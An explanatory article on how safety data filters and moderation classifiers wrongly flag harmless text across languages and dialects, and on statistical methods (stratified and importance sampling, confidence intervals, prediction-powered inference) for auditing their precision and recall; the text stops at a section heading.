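# Measuring the false positives of safety data filters across languages

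## What does a safety data filter do, and what is a false positive?

A safety data filter is a rule or classifier that removes or blocks harmful text. Developers of language models run these filters over the web pages they train on, and operators of chatbots and social platforms run them over what people and models write. What counts as harmful depends on the operator's policy and can include hate speech, threats, sexual content, encouragement of self-harm or instructions for crimes. A false positive is a harmless text that the filter flags as harmful, the opposite of the error in which it lets a harmful text through.

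Both errors vary between languages and between dialects of one language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) argues that both arise from identifying harm by its vocabulary. Systems that do this flag ordinary speech that resembles abuse and miss abuse that contains no recognisably abusive words. The argument is partly an inference, since most of the evidence for the two errors comes from different groups of speakers.

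### From web page to training set

Most web text for training starts in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A Polish page in the archive might, for example, be from a women's shelter and quote the threats that violent partners make. The pipeline behind *FineWeb2* (2025), a dataset of non-English web text, first drops every page whose address is on a list of adult sites, then extracts the text from the HTML. A language identifier scores how likely the text is to be English. About 40% of documents pass the cut-off of 0.65 and count as English. The developers built FineWeb2 from the other 60%, which would include the Polish page. If the software misidentified the page's language at this step, the page would go through another language's filters.

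Quality rules and deduplication come next. The rules detect signs of junk, such as sentences with many capitalised words. In the English pipeline of *Olmo 3* (2025), an open language model, for example, heuristic rules removed 76% of the pool and the English filter removed a further 2.5%.

The page reaches a safety filter only after this. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a Swiss model trained on 1,811 languages, describes the remaining steps. The developers removed pages from sites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, which reduced the English tokens by about 8% and the multilingual ones by 4%. They replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers. Then, in nine languages including Polish, a classifier gave each document a toxicity score, and the developers dropped the 5% with the highest scores in each language. A page full of quoted threats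 could easily be in that 5%.

Safety filters often remove less text than quality filters do. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) applied seven filters to English web text that mentioned named people. The two quality filters removed between 11% and 45% of the sentences, depending on the filter and on the gender and origin of the people mentioned. The five safety filters, two word lists and three toxicity classifiers, removed at most 4.2%. An audit that compares the raw crawl with the finished training set will therefore mostly measure quality filtering, at least in English.

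### One message through a moderation classifier

Suppose a woman asks a pharmacy's chatbot, in Portuguese, how many paracetamol tablets are dangerous, because her father loses count of his. Before the chatbot answers, the pharmacy's software can send her message to a moderation classifier. One such classifier, according to its developer guide, OpenAI's *Moderation*, returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, including hate, violence and instructions for self-harm. It also returns a yes-or-no flag for each category and one overall flag. The threshold is the score above which an output counts as a flag.

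The pharmacy then decides whether to block the message, send it to a human reviewer, or let it through and log it. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals, not as automatic blocking decisions. Even a chatbot's refusal can trigger a flag, because it discusses what the chatbot declines to help with. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so a policy based on earlier scores may need recalibrating.

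### Kinds of filter

The simplest filter is a blocklist, which removes any text containing a listed word or sends it for review. It uses almost no compute and ignores context. The blocklist used to filter the C4 training corpus, for instance, consists of sexual vocabulary.

A trained classifier learns from texts that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The Apertus developers used a multilingual language model to turn each document into a list of numbers, and trained a small neural network for each language to turn those numbers into a score. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a similar classifier, built on the older language model BERT, in a pipeline for web data up to October 2025. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, such a classifier infers the policy from what the labelled examples have in common, without ever being given the policy itself. If a language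 has few labelled examples, the classifier has little from which to infer the policy.

The third family uses a language model as the judge. It includes guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy together with the text and returns a verdict with its reasoning, so a developer can change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform it, and that the model needs a lot of time and computing power. Sabadin and colleagues cite two guard models reported to support 17 and 119 languages, though much of the multilingual data behind such models is machine-translated from English.

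These families can behave more alike than their designs suggest. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran two blocklists, two classifiers and three guard models over the same English web sentences. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two of the guard models agreed with the C4 blocklist at about 0.50, and the third at 0.25. The two guard models that agreed most with each other reached only 0.60.

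Good judges are expensive to use, so operators often screen content with a cheaper filter first. For topics such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, and a slower reasoning model reviews only what they pass on. The classifiers are tuned to miss little. People can also do the second review. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) found about half of all hateful tweets among the 3.2% that classifiers scored highest, so reviewers who start with the highest-scored tweets find far more hate than reviewers who read tweets at random.

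### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

A text is harmful or harmless, and the filter flags it or keeps it.

| | Filter flags it | Filter keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful text** | true positive (harm caught) | false negative (harm missed) |
| **Harmless text** | false positive (wrongly flagged) | true negative (rightly kept) |

All the basic measures are ratios of these cells:

- Recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags: true positives divided by the whole top row.
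- The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the filter flags: false positives divided by the whole bottom row.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful: true positives divided by the whole left column.
- Prevalence is the share of all texts that are harmful: the top row divided by everything.

Recall and the false positive rate each stay within one row. Precision mixes the two rows, and the mix depends on how much harmful text there was to begin with. Write π for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Out of all texts, a share πr is harmful and flagged, and a share (1−π)f is harmless and flagged, so

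precision = πr / (πr + (1−π)f).

A hypothetical filter catches 90% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. It screens 100,000 texts in each of two languages. Harmful texts make up 5% of the total in the first language and 0.2% in the second.

| Per 100,000 texts | 5% harmful | 0.2% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 4,500 | 180 |
| Harmful, missed | 500 | 20 |
| Harmless, flagged | 1,900 | 1,996 |
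| Harmless, kept | 93,100 | 97,804 |
| Precision | 70% | 8% |

The filter has the same error rates in both languages, but about seven in ten of its flags are correct in the first language, compared with fewer than one in ten in the second.

Such differences in prevalence do occur. In a study by Tonneau and colleagues, trained native speakers labelled 30,000 random tweets in each of eight languages, all from one day in September 2022. Hateful tweets made up 0.60% of the French sample, 0.19% of the English and 0.11% of the Portuguese. The imaginary filter above would have a precision of about 21% in French, 8% in English and 5% in Portuguese. For every hateful tweet it caught, it would flag about four harmless ones in French and twenty in Portuguese. To reach 50% precision in Portuguese at the same recall, it could flag no more than about one in a thousand harmless tweets. The prevalence estimates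 are rough, since they rest on 181 hateful tweets in French and only 32 in Portuguese.

We can use the same formula to see why a second stage is worth adding. If a better judge reviews everything the first filter flags, and confirms 95% of the harmful texts and 10% of the harmless ones, overall recall falls from 90% to 85.5%. But the false positive rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, and precision in the language with 0.2% prevalence rises from 8% to 46%. Even a perfect judge can't recover harmful texts that the first filter missed, because it only reviews flagged texts.

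An operator with a single filter can only move its threshold. Raising it spares more harmless text but lets more harmful text through. Tonneau and colleagues tested the best classifier they could find for each of eight languages, and no threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any of them. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) summarizes this trade-off for the company's moderation model with one number per harm category, the area under the precision-recall curve, which ranges from 0.64 for threatening harassment to 0.95 for sexual content. OpenAI gives no figures by language and says only that accuracy improved across forty languages compared with the previous model. Because precision depends on the prevalence of harmful text, the per-category figures hold only for the mix of texts in the test set.

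Whether a flag is a false positive depends on the policy and the context. In the Twitter study, an average of 38% of the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores were profane or insulting but did not attack a protected group. Those flags were errors under Twitter's hate speech policy, but many would have been correct under a policy against insults. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of the message "don't tell your mum about our chats", which may come from an adult stranger or from an older sibling planning a surprise present. A filter that uses only the text will treat both cases the same way, so it will get one of them wrong.

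### What a false positive costs

A pretraining filter removes documents from the text a model first learns from. When it drops the shelter's page, the page stays online and the shelter never finds out, but the model has one fewer Polish text on domestic violence to learn from. This matters little if a hundred similar pages pass the filter, and more if none do.

A false positive on a social platform suppresses a person's harmless speech. Filters are known to misclassify harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. Sabadin and colleagues describe a test in which four models, two of them commercial moderation services, classed most such sentences as hateful. These errors harm an identifiable author, who often belongs to the group the filter is supposed to protect.

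A false positive in a chatbot makes it refuse a legitimate request. The woman who asked about paracetamol gets no answer, but she notices at once and can rephrase the question or ring a doctor.

Sabadin and colleagues note that if an operator makes a filter less sensitive to reduce false positives in one dialect, speakers of that dialect also lose protection from abuse. Stranisci and colleagues accounted for both risks in their annotation by asking whether to remove a text and what harm might follow from keeping or removing it.

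The removal rate is the share of all texts that a filter removes, harmful and harmless together, so it doesn't show any of these problems. It equals πr + (1−π)f, and very different filters can have the same rate. In the worked example, the filter removes 6.4% of texts in the first language and only 2.2% in the second, but it removes slightly more harmless texts in the second.

The Apertus rule fixes the removal rate in advance by dropping the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each language. If 0.2% of the documents in a language are harmful, at least 96% of what the rule removes is harmless, even with a perfect classifier. If 10% are harmful, at least half of the harmful documents stay in. There is still a reason to cut by rank, which is that a single score threshold could behave very differently from one language to the next. The Apertus developers trained their classifiers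 on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts, a balance unlikely to match the web, so calibration (how well scores match the true frequency of harm) is doubtful. Cutting by rank gives every language the same removal rate, but the error rates remain unknown. Removal rates also don't show whose text was removed or whether anyone needed it.

### Varieties and low-resource languages

Linguists use "variety" to mean a language or a dialect when the distinction does not matter. A low-resource language has little digital text or little labelled data, but there is no agreed threshold. Sabadin and colleagues use the term without giving a number. Other projects set a threshold in practice by leaving some languages out. Tonneau and colleagues considered only languages with at least one public academic dataset of hate speech. The Apertus developers filtered for toxicity in nine languages, and *Getting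 Your Indices in a Row* (2025), a paper on searching the Apertus training data, describes the rest as low-resource data left as it was. Because the developers did not apply the toxicity filter to those languages, it has no false positives there and catches no harmful text.

A language can have plenty of text and still get no safety filter. Arabic, Turkish and Indonesian meet the Twitter study's condition but are not among the nine languages that Apertus filters. Neither is Japanese, which accounted for a fifth of all original tweets on the day of the Twitter sample. Sabadin and colleagues observe that the best-documented dialect penalty affects African American English, a variety of the best-resourced language in the field, so a shortage of data cannot fully explain such penalties.

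## How can precision and recall be estimated in a corpus too large to read?

Precision, recall and the false positive rate depend on counts of harmful and harmless texts among those the filter removes and those it keeps, and nobody can read ten million documents to get those counts. Two older fields have the same problem. Researchers who test search engines want to know how many of the relevant documents a search returned. Lawyers who must hand over relevant documents in a lawsuit use software to find them, and then have to show that it found enough. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) notes that parties have faced sanctions for missing their stated targets. The methods of both fields apply to safety data filters if "relevant" is replaced with "harmful" and "returned" with "removed".

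### One sample on each side of the filter

Suppose a filter has removed 400,000 documents from a corpus of 10 million in one language. An auditor draws 400 of the removed documents at random, and native speakers judge 120 of them harmful, so the estimated precision is 30%. Each sampled document represents 1,000 removed ones, so the filter removed about 120,000 harmful documents and 280,000 harmless ones.

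That sample contains no information about the harmful documents the filter missed, so the auditor needs a second sample, from the 9.6 million documents the filter kept. Lawyers call this an elusion test, where elusion is the share of kept documents that are harmful. The speakers find 4 harmful documents in a sample of 2,000, an elusion of 0.2%. Each document in this sample represents 4,800 kept documents, so the filter missed about 19,200 harmful ones.

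| Estimated documents | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 120,000 | 19,200 | 139,200 |
| Harmless | 280,000 | 9,580,800 | 9,860,800 |
| All | 400,000 | 9,600,000 | 10,000,000 |

Recall is 120,000 out of 139,200, or about 86%. The false positive rate is 280,000 out of 9,860,800, or about 2.8%. These estimates assume that the developer saved the removed documents. If the pipeline deletes them, auditors cannot estimate precision later.

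Elusion can't replace recall. If 0.2% of the texts in a language are harmful, a filter that removes nothing has an elusion of 0.2%, the same as the filter above, but a recall of zero.

Sampling removed and kept documents separately lets the auditor decide how many of each to label. If the auditor had drawn all 2,400 documents at random from the whole corpus, only about 96 would have been documents the filter removed, too few for a good estimate of precision.

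### How far off the recall estimate could be

The recall figure rests on four documents. Another random sample of 2,000 might easily contain two, or seven. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty, and for a proportion near zero a good choice is the Wilson interval. If a share p of n sampled documents is harmful, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√((p(1−p) + z²/4n)/n)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 4 out of 2,000 the limits are 0.08% and 0.51%, or about 7,500 and 49,000 missed documents. With the harmful removals held at 120,000, recall lies between about 71% and 94%.

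The simpler textbook interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1−p)/n), would put recall between 76% and 99.7%. It extends equally far on both sides of the estimate, although when the estimated share is small, the true share can be much further above it than below it. If the sample contains no harmful documents, the interval has zero width. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, tested both formulas for samples of 20 documents. On average, the textbook intervals contained the true share 85% of the time, and the Wilson intervals contained it the intended 95% of the time.

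The 120,000 is also an estimate. The Wilson interval for 120 out of 400 puts precision between 26% and 35%, which gives a false positive rate between 2.7% and 3.0%. Recall remains very uncertain after the same audit. The false positive rate is easier to estimate because the corpus contains so many harmless documents that miscounting the harmful ones the filter kept by 20,000 would barely change the harmless total.

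To combine the uncertainty of the two samples, write R₁ for the estimated harmful documents removed and R₀ for those missed. Webber gives the approximate variance of recall as

Var(recall) = [Var(R₁)·R₀² + Var(R₀)·R₁²] / (R₁ + R₀)⁴.

In the worked audit, about 98% of this variance comes from the kept sample. The formula gives a standard error of 6 percentage points and a symmetric interval from 74% to 98%. Webber compared nine kinds of recall interval in simulations, and the symmetric ones did badly when harm was rare. In simulations modelled on legal document review, nominal 95% symmetric intervals contained the true recall only 86% of the time.

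The method that Webber recommends has three steps:

1. For each side of the filter, the auditor works out how probable every possible number of harmful documents is, given the sample.
2. A computer draws a pair of numbers from these two distributions, calculates recall from them, and repeats this tens of thousands of times.
3. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

For the worked audit this gives roughly 72% to 95%, close to the range from the Wilson interval on the four documents alone.

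Estimates from real audits can be more uncertain than this. One team in a 2009 exercise on legal search had an estimated recall of 78%, with an interval of 45% to 93% by Webber's method. The symmetric interval for the same team extended to 107%.

Small samples also tend to overstate recall. Webber describes a search that found 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, a true recall of 25%. With 100 documents sampled from the search results and 100 from the rest, the estimates averaged 31%. The number of missed documents is in the denominator of recall, so underestimating it raises the recall estimate by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. In the worked corpus, an auditor who sampled only 200 kept documents would find nothing harmful about two times in three, and could then report a recall of 100%. Webber warns that developers who evaluate their own systems therefore have an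 incentive to keep the sample small.

Giving the kept documents a larger share of the labels can narrow the recall interval. Webber found that giving 20% of the labels to the retrieved documents and 80% to the rest came reasonably close to the narrowest recall interval in a range of situations, though it made precision estimates less certain. The worked audit is already near that split, at 17% and 83%, so narrowing its interval further requires more labels overall. Labeling 8,000 kept documents and finding 16 harmful ones would put recall between 79% and 91%. Quadrupling the number of labels halves the interval's width.

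### Testing until the filter passes

A developer may audit a filter, find the result disappointing, adjust the threshold and audit again. A common version of this in legal review is "accept on zero", where reviewers stop as soon as a random sample of the unreviewed documents contains nothing relevant. Lewis and colleagues show that such rules are biased because reviewers are more likely to stop on a lucky sample.

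For the filter above, with its elusion of 0.2%, a random sample of 500 kept documents has a 37% chance of containing no harmful ones. If the developer makes three adjustments that change nothing and draws a new sample after each, there is a 75% chance that at least one sample will contain no harmful documents. The developer would then release the filter with a certificate, even though it had not improved. An auditor can prevent this by fixing the number of tests and the pass mark in advance, or by reserving a sample that nobody has used for tuning for a final test.

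### Sampling where harm is likely

Nearly all the labels on documents the filter kept only confirm that they are harmless. If the filter removes everything that scores above a threshold, its scores can help choose which kept documents to label, because documents just below the threshold are more likely to be harmful than those with the lowest scores.

In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the documents into groups, called strata, and samples each at its own rate. Suppose the auditor separates the 5% of kept documents with the highest scores, 480,000 in all, from the other 9.12 million. With the same budget of 2,000 labels, the auditor finds 20 harmful documents among 500 sampled from the high-scoring group and none among 1,500 from the low-scoring group.

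Because the auditor deliberately sampled more heavily where harm was common, each sampled document must be weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. A document from the high-scoring group had a 500 in 480,000 chance, so it counts for 960 documents. One from the low-scoring group counts for 6,080. All 20 missed documents in the sample came from the high-scoring group, so the weighted estimate is 20 × 960 = 19,200 missed documents, and recall is again 86%. Without the weights, the raw total of 20 out of 2,000 would wrongly give an elusion of 1% and a recall of 56%.

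Its interval is narrower. The auditor computes a Wilson interval for each group and combines the distances from estimate to limit by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Recall then lies between about 73% and 91%.

| Design for the kept documents | Labels | Harmful found | Recall, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 200 | 0 | 40% to 100% |
| Random | 2,000 | 4 | 71% to 94% |
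| Stratified by score | 2,000 | 20 | 73% to 91% |
| Random | 8,000 | 16 | 79% to 91% |

The lower limit has barely moved because of the low-scoring group. Finding no harmful documents in a sample of 1,500 from that group is still compatible with 0.26% of the group being harmful, which would be 23,000 documents. If the group contains only about 1,000 harmful documents, the stratified estimate varies half as much from sample to sample as the random one, and a random sample would need 8,000 labels to match it. But the sample alone can't establish that the number is that low. Claiming the full reduction in labels requires trusting the classifier's ranking, and the audit is supposed to test whether the classifier can be trusted.

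This matters most for varieties that the classifier handles badly. If speakers of a dialect use terms of abuse that the classifier has never seen, texts containing those terms will score low and fall into the large group with few labels. The weights keep the estimate of missed documents correct on average but make it less stable. A single harmful document among the 1,500 would add 6,080 to the missed total and lower recall from 86% to 83%.

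A standard rule allocates labels to each group in proportion to N√(p(1−p)), where N is the size of the group and p is its share of harmful documents. With about 1,000 harmful documents in the low-scoring group, the rule would split the labels almost evenly. The auditor gave that group three quarters of the labels because nobody knew its share of harmful documents beforehand.

An auditor can also stratify the removed documents by score. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) shows that a classifier's outputs alone are enough to form useful strata for estimating its accuracy. Strata can also be based on other features. For example, an auditor who suspects that a filter misses abuse in one dialect can make that dialect a stratum.

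#### A separate chance for every document

Instead of stratifying the corpus into a few groups, the auditor can use importance sampling, which gives each document its own chance of selection. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020), a paper on evaluation when one class is very rare, describes stratification as less effective than importance sampling at reducing variance.

Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has used such a design every day for more than a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it works. The platform wants to know what share of views went to content that breaks a given policy. Each item gets a weight

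w = C^ν (s^γ + ε),

where C is its number of views, s its risk score from a safety model, and ν and γ control how much each counts. The small constant ε ensures that every item has some chance of selection, including items with very low scores. An item's chance on each draw is its weight divided by the sum of all weights, and the estimate divides each sampled item's contribution by that chance. The score decides only which items to label and never serves as a label itself. If the safety model gets worse, the estimates become less precise but not biased.

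An auditor of a text corpus could replace views with document length to measure the share of words lost instead of the share of documents.

Very uneven weights waste labels because a few heavily weighted documents dominate the estimate. Dobi and colleagues monitor this with the effective sample size, (Σa)²/Σa², where a is the weight each sampled item carries in the estimate. The stratified audit above has an effective sample size of about 1,650 out of 2,000, which is a small loss for finding 20 harmful documents instead of 4. In simulations, the Pinterest team found that this trade-off was reasonable for γ between 0.5 and 2 and much worse beyond that range.

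One such sample can serve many purposes, because the platform stores each item's views by country and other segments, and calculates a separate estimate for each segment. But if a language makes up only 0.1% of a corpus, a sample of 2,000 documents drawn without regard to language will contain about two in that language. An auditor who wants an estimate for that language has to sample it separately.

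### Judging only what some system found

Search researchers long relied on a less laborious method called pooling. In TREC (the Text REtrieval Conference), an annual series of experiments run by the US standards institute NIST, research groups test their systems on the same documents and queries. The highest-ranked documents from each system, often the top 100, form a pool. Assessors judge the documents in the pool and treat all others as irrelevant.

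Pooling works well for comparing systems. Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable Are The Results Of Large-scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, found that TREC measured systems' relative performance reliably but overestimated their recall, because assessors had probably never seen many of the relevant documents. According to a NIST summary of that study, the missing documents were spread fairly evenly across systems but very unevenly across topics. A pool can therefore rank systems accurately but give little information about how much they missed on a given topic.

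Recall measured within the pool is an overestimate because the denominator omits the harmful documents that every filter missed. Suppose a second filter runs on the corpus from the worked audit and removes 110,000 harmful documents, 100,000 of which the first filter also removed. Together the two filters removed 130,000 harmful documents. The first filter's recall within the pool is 120,000 out of 130,000, or 92%, but its estimated recall in the whole corpus is 86%, because the corpus also contains 9,200 harmful documents that both filters missed. If the second filter had caught only documents that the first also caught, the first filter's recall within the pool would have been 100%.

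Pools improve when they draw on more systems and on systems that work differently. Safety filters may be too similar, given the agreement that Stranisci and colleagues measured between some guard models and a simple blocklist. Pools also get worse as the collection grows, because a pool of fixed size fills up with documents that contain the query's own words, and relevant documents that are worded differently stay unjudged. For harmful text, the equivalent would be a pool full of familiar slurs that contains little coded abuse.

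Some evaluations of safety filters use pools and don't report recall. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) started with 3,000 Polish prompts and had annotators label only the ones that at least one classifier had flagged, so they reported no recall for this set. This is better than reporting recall within the pool, which readers could mistake for recall over all 3,000 prompts.

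Evaluators can correct for an incomplete pool by adding a random sample of the documents that no system returned. Soboroff's *A Comparison of Pooled and Sampled Relevance Judgments* reports that assessors at TREC in 2006 judged both a pool and a deep random sample of a very large collection to measure how incomplete and biased the pool was. The legal search exercises at TREC went further and made the pool part of a stratified design. The organisers grouped documents into strata by which combination of teams had returned them, and sampled the stratum that no team had returned at a low rate. An auditor comparing several filters on one language could copy this design directly.

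### Adding labels from a model

A language model can label millions of documents for less than people charge to label thousands. At Pinterest, a model does the routine labelling, and Dobi and colleagues report that this cuts the cost by more than a factor of ten. But in a corpus where harmful documents are rare, even a very low error rate distorts the result.

Suppose a model judge reads all 9.6 million documents the filter kept, and flags 90% of the harmful ones and 0.3% of the harmless ones. Since 0.2% of the documents are harmful, it flags 0.18% of the total correctly and 0.30% wrongly. An auditor who treated every flag as correct would count 46,000 harmful documents that the filter missed, instead of 19,200, and would estimate the filter's recall at 72%.

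If m is the share of documents the judge flags, r its recall and f its false positive rate, the true share of harmful documents is

(m − f) / (r − f).

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, for imperfect medical tests. Here it requires a very precise value of f. If the auditor took f to be 0.25% when it was really 0.30%, the estimated elusion would be 0.26% instead of 0.20%. Measuring f to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 46,000 human-labeled harmless documents, many more than the original audit needed.

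*Prediction-powered inference* avoids estimating r and f separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the judge's average over a large number N of documents. They then subtract the judge's average error on a small random sample of n documents that people have also labelled:

estimate = (average judge label over N) − (average of judge label minus human label over n).

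The estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is. Its variance is σ²(judge − human)/n + σ²(judge)/N, and the second term is negligible when N is very large. If the judge and the human labellers rarely disagree, the interval is therefore much narrower than one from the human labels alone. Survey statisticians have long known this method as the difference estimator.

When harm is rare, the method gives a smaller standard error than plain human labelling only if disagreements between the judge and the human labels are rarer than harmful documents. This roughly means that more than half of the judge's flags must be correct. Only 38% of the flags from the judge above are correct, so with 2,000 human labels, using it would make the standard error 26% larger than ignoring it. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless documents instead of 0.3%, using it would make the standard error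 about 40% smaller than ignoring it.

*PPI++* (2023) deals with this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a weight λ, estimated from the data. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only human labels, and at λ = 1 it is the original formula. The best λ removes a share of the variance equal to the squared correlation between judge and human labels. When harm is rare, this share is close to the judge's recall times its precision, 0.90 × 0.38, or about a third. The 2,000 human labels would then give an estimate about as precise as 3,000 human labels would give without the judge.

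The auditor has to estimate that weight, λ, from the same few human labels, though. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, this makes the estimate worse than using human labels alone unless the correlation exceeds 1/√(n−2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.07 for 200. Harm labels are not normally distributed, and the number of harmful documents in the sample limits how well λ can be estimated. If the sample contains none, the estimated correlation and λ are both zero, and the method returns an elusion of zero whatever the judge flagged. The paper also found that using the same labels to choose λ and to calculate the interval makes the interval too narrow. Splitting the labels in half avoids this but leaves fewer for choosing λ.

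The judge must also not be trained on the audit labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that such training would make the judge's errors on the audited documents look smaller than they are, which again makes the interval too narrow. The rule applies even in languages with little labelled data, where the audit sample may be the best training set available.

The judge may be more useful for deciding what people should read. Suppose the auditor makes the 46,000 documents it flags one stratum and the rest another, then assigns 500 of 2,000 human labels to the flagged stratum and 1,500 to the rest. The estimate of missed documents then varies about 40% as much as one from a random sample, because people check 500 of the judge's flags, whereas a random sample of 2,000 would contain about ten. As with the filter's own scores, the interval will not reflect the whole gain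 if people find no missed documents in the larger stratum.

### What 200 labels can establish

In a small language, the auditor may have one or two native speakers for a few days. Suppose the corpus contains 100,000 documents, the filter has removed 4,000, and the speakers can label 200.

An operator can label 100 removed documents and 100 kept ones. If 30 of the removed documents are harmful, precision is between 22% and 40%, and the false positive rate is between about 2.4% and 3.2%. Both ranges are narrow enough to act on. An operator who expected most removals to be correct now knows that most are wrong, and that the filter removes around 3% of the language's harmless documents.

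The 100 kept documents are much less informative. If none are harmful, the Wilson interval for the harmful share still extends to 3.7%, which would mean the filter missed about 3,600 harmful documents. It removed an estimated 1,200, so recall could be anywhere from 25% to 100%.

The second hundred labels are more useful for showing that recall is low than for estimating it. Suppose the speakers label 100 of the 2,000 highest-scoring kept documents and find 10 harmful ones. With 95% confidence, there are at least 110 harmful documents in that group, so recall is at most about 92%, and lower if kept documents with lower scores are also harmful. This shows that the filter misses harmful documents, but not how many it misses in total. To rule out a large total, the auditor would need to sample from all the kept documents and have more of them labeled than this budget allows.

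Specialised methods don't remove this limit. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) uses importance sampling to test classifiers on rare categories with very few labels, and notes that few methods attempt this. Some alternatives estimate the whole precision-recall curve from the classifier's scores, but their assumptions only hold once people have labelled hundreds of examples.

Another way to estimate recall is to start from harmful texts and count how many the filter catches. Lewis and colleagues calculate that if a random sample contains 14 relevant documents and the system has found all of them, recall is at least 80% with 95% confidence. If the system has missed one, the lower bound falls to about 70%. A sample with one miss needs 22 relevant documents to support the 80% bound.

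At the worked audit's prevalence of 1.4%, a random sample would need about 1,000 documents to contain 14 harmful ones. The speakers could instead spend an afternoon collecting 14 threats and slurs they know from experience. Such a collection can reveal that a filter doesn't recognise the language's most common insults. However, it is not a random sample of the harm in the corpus, so the 80% guarantee does not apply, and catching all 14 would show only that the filter recognises the kinds of abuse the speakers thought of.

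## Who decides whether a removed text was harmless?

In the worked audit, native speakers judged 120 of 400 removed documents harmful, and every later figure depends on those judgements being correct. But people disagree about what is harmful, and language models' labels differ from people's. If the labels are wrong, precision, recall and the false positive rate are wrong too. Labelling more documents narrows the intervals around these estimates but doesn't correct the error.

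### What annotators know about a dialect

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 English tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for toxic language. They used software to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English. This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the second.

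Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier marked 46% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English more typical of White Americans. The second classifier's false positive rates for abusive tweets were 26% and 4.5%, respectively. The true gaps may be larger, because the team tested the classifiers against the same crowdworkers' labels. If an annotator and a classifier both mistake a harmless tweet for an offensive one, the test counts this as a correct detection.

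The team then ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets. One group of workers saw only the tweet. A second group also saw its likely dialect and was told to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. A third group was asked to consider the author's likely race directly. The share of African American English tweets that workers said could offend someone fell from 42.5% in the first group to 33% in the second and 30% in the third.

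Some workers may have realised that a word they took for an insult is ordinary in the dialect. Others may have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced, a possibility the researchers raise. About 75% of the workers were White. The experiment shows that labels depend on what annotators know about the speaker, but it can't show which labels were right.

### What annotators believe

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive (correlation −0.51). For harmless posts in African American English, racist beliefs had a correlation of only 0.09 with rating the posts as racist, and no attitude predicted how offensive people found them. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, some of them vulgar, and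 conservative raters did find the African American English posts somewhat more offensive than other raters did.

Annotators' beliefs affected their ratings of real abuse far more than their ratings of harmless dialect in the larger study, but affected both about equally in the smaller one. An auditor who recruits annotators without asking about their attitudes could underestimate both the anti-Black abuse a filter misses and the harmless dialect posts it wrongly flags.

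Matching annotators to authors by race may not help much. Black and White participants in the larger study did not differ significantly in how offensive they found African American English. But only 13% of participants were Black, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. Sap and colleagues suggest recruiting people who speak the dialect, or who understand that its vocabulary is not inherently toxic.

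### Would people keep what the filters remove?

Stranisci and colleagues asked annotators this question directly. Their sentences came from 102,727 English documents in Common Crawl and mentioned a gender or a region of origin. The study covered four pretraining filters: a list of slurs, the C4 blocklist of sexual vocabulary, the toxicity classifier from the Dolma training corpus, and HateBERT, a classifier retrained on posts from banned Reddit communities. It also covered three guard models: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the academic model MD-Judge.

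Two annotators read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guard models flagged. At face value, the filters' precision is therefore 11.5% and the guard models' is 8.7%.

Their most common reason for keeping a sentence, given 76 times, was that it contained practical information. One such sentence, which the Dolma classifier had flagged, describes how doctors scrape a wart to examine it. They also cited political viewpoints 54 times and the representation of a group 37 times. Their most common reason for removing a sentence, given 41 times, was that it treated sex workers as commodities.

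An annotator can see some harm in a sentence and still decide to keep it because they think removing it would do more harm. The two precision figures are therefore lower than they would be if the annotators had only judged whether each sentence was harmful.

#### Two annotators and a selective sample

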